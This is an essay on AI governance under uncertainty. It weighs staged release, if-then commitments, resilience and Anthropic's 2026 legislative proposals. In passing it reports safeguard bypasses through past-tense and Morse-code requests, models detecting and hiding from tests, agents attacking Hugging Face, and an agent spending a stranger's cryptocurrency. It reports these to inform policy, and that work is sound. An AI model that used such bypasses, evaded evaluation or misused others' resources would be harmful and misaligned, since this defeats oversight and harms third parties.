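David Collingridge's dilemma is that technologies are easiest to change before anyone knows their effects. He wanted people to compare options by asking how soon they would notice a mistake, how long it would take to correct, and how much they would lose in the meantime. Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow and can build either one large power station over ten years or ten small ones, one each year. If demand grows only half as much as expected, a company building small stations can stop after five, though it may pay more per unit of electricity for that flexibility.

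AI companies face a similar choice when they release a model. They can offer it through an online service, which lets them monitor use and withdraw the model, or they can publish its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company cannot recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Publishing weights also has benefits, especially for researchers with little money. A company can get some of the advantages of each by starting with a small group of users, moving to an online service, and deciding about the weights last. But even an online model can become hard to withdraw. The report notes that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the organisations that have come to depend on the model.

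Rules can be hard to correct too. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a short paper on AI policy, argues that companies adapt to regulation, for example by splitting up a system so that each part falls below a legal threshold. The harm may then move somewhere less visible while compliance seems to improve. Paz recommends testing each rule in a simulation first, then monitoring and revising it. Monitoring and revising rules is sensible, but simulation is less reliable because it also forecasts how companies will respond, and they may do something its designers did not think of.

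### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need rules that they can revise because they often have to act before the evidence is clear. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. A government that acts too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

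One reason for the delay is that tests before release miss many problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. In another case, users could get round a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at detecting when someone is testing them. The value of waiting therefore depends on which tests are run during that time, and running more of the usual ones may teach people little.

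The dilemma is less severe if governments have choices besides acting fully and waiting. One is to require the gathering of evidence, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report proposes that developers publish more about their systems, that outside experts test them, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that developers be required to report harmful incidents while users may do so voluntarily. It recommends starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that minor cases do not overwhelm officials, and widening it as they learn. To calculate a failure rate from the reports, officials would also need to know how many tasks the systems had completed.

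Bommasani and colleagues also argue that governments should consider evidence beyond observed harms, including simulations, attempts to make systems misbehave, and comparisons with earlier industries. They point out that people could foresee the destruction from a nuclear weapon without ever seeing one go off. But this case was unusually favourable for prediction, because before the first bomb test physicists had already measured how uranium and plutonium nuclei split and had run a controlled chain reaction. Even so, their guesses about the size of the explosion varied widely. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. The nuclear example therefore refutes the strong constructivist view that only observed failures count, but it doesn't show how much trust a prediction about AI deserves.

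Their historical comparisons have a similar weakness. They describe how tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking and how energy companies knew about climate risks from internal work, and infer that outsiders should check what companies say about safety. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies publish far more about their risks than the tobacco and energy companies did. Others said that most of the cases were policies that had worked, and asked for some that had failed. The second criticism is more serious, because someone who studies only successful rules can't tell what distinguishes them from unsuccessful ones.

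*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) suggests ways to make predictions more disciplined. For risks that have not yet occurred, it recommends *prospective risk analysis*, which other industries already use. In an event tree, for example, analysts start with a fault and trace what could follow, estimating the probability of each branch. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of one another's answers, and then revise their own. The paper also recommends field tests that begin under tight control and expand gradually, as drug trials do.

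A developer would combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Song and colleagues think it should cover the system's whole life and its interaction with the outside world, including whether the company has a procedure for telling senior managers about worrying behaviour. They accept that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability, so the argument can't rest on tests alone. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. A good safety case would have to explain why the system would still be safe if it had an undiscovered fault of this kind.

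Some AI companies already combine prediction and observation in *if-then commitments*. A company imagines a danger, chooses a test result that would be a sign of it, and promises certain precautions if a model produces that result. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025. That year several also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies acted on test results instead of waiting for an attack or stopping because of every attack they could imagine.

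If-then commitments settle in advance what would count as enough evidence, which makes it harder for a company to change its standards when a profitable model is ready. But most commitments are voluntary, and companies choose different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues say there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The method also fails if a model can recognise the test and hide the capability, because the condition will then seem unmet.

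### Resilience and extraordinary measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like a normal technology, would rather prepare society for harm from AI than restrict the models. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI is abnormally dangerous and may justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain products. In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary measure: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order. They don't reject all such measures, but think that a measure needs stronger justification for each mark it has.

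Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restrictions on AI may not work. Countries have managed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. They think models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would need increasingly strict controls. It might have to license models, ban the publication of weights or even stop researchers from moving abroad. If the controls then failed, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

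Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience instead, and take examples from computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software in the same way. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

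In the earlier example, a society resilient enough to halve the loss from 200 to 100 would raise the value of going ahead from 1.6 to 5.6. This benefit would remain even if nobody could predict whether the technology was harmful, which is much of the reason Wildavsky liked resilience. But resilience doesn't help against a loss that nobody can reduce. Resilience also requires some anticipation. For example, a government screens DNA orders because someone has predicted that an attacker would have to buy DNA.

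Resilience can also be a reason for delay. If people learn nothing while they wait but prepare enough to halve the loss, waiting is worth 5.04, more than three times as much as going ahead unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They regard a voluntary scheme for such testing as only mildly extraordinary. Their observation that restrictions gain only a few months is therefore more a reason to use those months well than a reason to reject restrictions.

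Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people misusing AI, and parts of it apply less well when the AI system itself causes the harm. They object that restrictions burden toolmakers for what criminals do. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two months after the essay was published, OpenAI had both made the agents and was running them. A rule about how companies contain their own agents would restrict those most directly responsible, so by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard it would need less justification than a ban on publishing model weights.

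They also admit that resilience has a large practical problem. It requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and work together, which the American government has not been good at. They suspect that restrictions on companies are tempting partly because the president can impose them alone. They would rather repair normal policymaking. That is a reasonable aim, but anyone choosing between the two approaches has to compare restrictions with the resilience governments will probably build rather than the resilience they ought to build.

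### What a government must show before it acts

Two proposals from autumn 2026 differ greatly on how much evidence a government needs before it can stop an AI model. Both came from the AI company Anthropic or its chief executive.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would assess the models and have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing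 an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would then have to persuade a federal court, making a detailed case of its own in addition to anything the evaluators had said. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety campaign group Encode complained that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

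Under the bill, anticipated harm counts as evidence even if no failure has happened yet. But the government still bears the burden of proof, and the harm must be imminent. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of helping someone kill 60 people next month, and another has a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills ten million, at a date nobody can guess. The expected number of deaths is 54 for the first model and 200,000 for the second. The first clearly meets the bill's standard, but a court might well decide that the second does not, because nobody could show that the pandemic was imminent. The standard is therefore weakest against rare, irreversible disasters, where waiting for clearer evidence is most dangerous.

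Critics had other objections to the bill. Hashim reports that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. The bill would override several state laws on advanced AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could correct a mistake in the rules. This is a serious defect by Collingridge's standard, because Congress acts slowly while AI changes quickly. Hashim does approve of the bill's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

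Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing because a company that circulates a draft is telling Congress what it would accept.

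Involving a court still makes sense because officials can abuse a power to block products. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying example of such control. A law could guard against abuse without requiring so much proof at the start. Judges already grant temporary orders on less evidence than a final judgment needs. A law could let them delay a model for a month on moderate evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer delay. Evaluators would then have time to investigate, and the developer would lose little if the suspicion proved false.

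The second proposal came a month later from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

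A large increase in a model's ability would be enough to start this waiting period, and the government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The developer would therefore bear the burden of everyone's ignorance for a limited time. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how carefully people build it. If he is right, a delay can be valuable even when it reveals nothing about the original danger. In the earlier example, waiting would be worth 7.11 if engineers used the delay to reduce the chance of harm from 4% to 1%.

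Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. These are forecasts too, and his company profits if others believe the second and third. That is a reason to want the outside evaluators he proposes, though it doesn't make the forecasts false.

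According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would shape the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. A law could reduce this problem by applying only to the most capable models, but it would need a threshold, and companies might build a series of models that each stayed just below it.

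Other critics doubt that short delays achieve much. Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. One company's delay does little if its rivals keep working, which is a reason to require a waiting period by law, and eventually by international agreement.

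A legal wait of 60 to 90 days might also be too short for people to learn what they most need to know. OpenAI took nearly three months to discover that one of its agents had paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. A law could instead set 90 days as the minimum and extend the wait until evaluators had finished a stated list of checks. Developers would then have a reason to make their systems easier to check.
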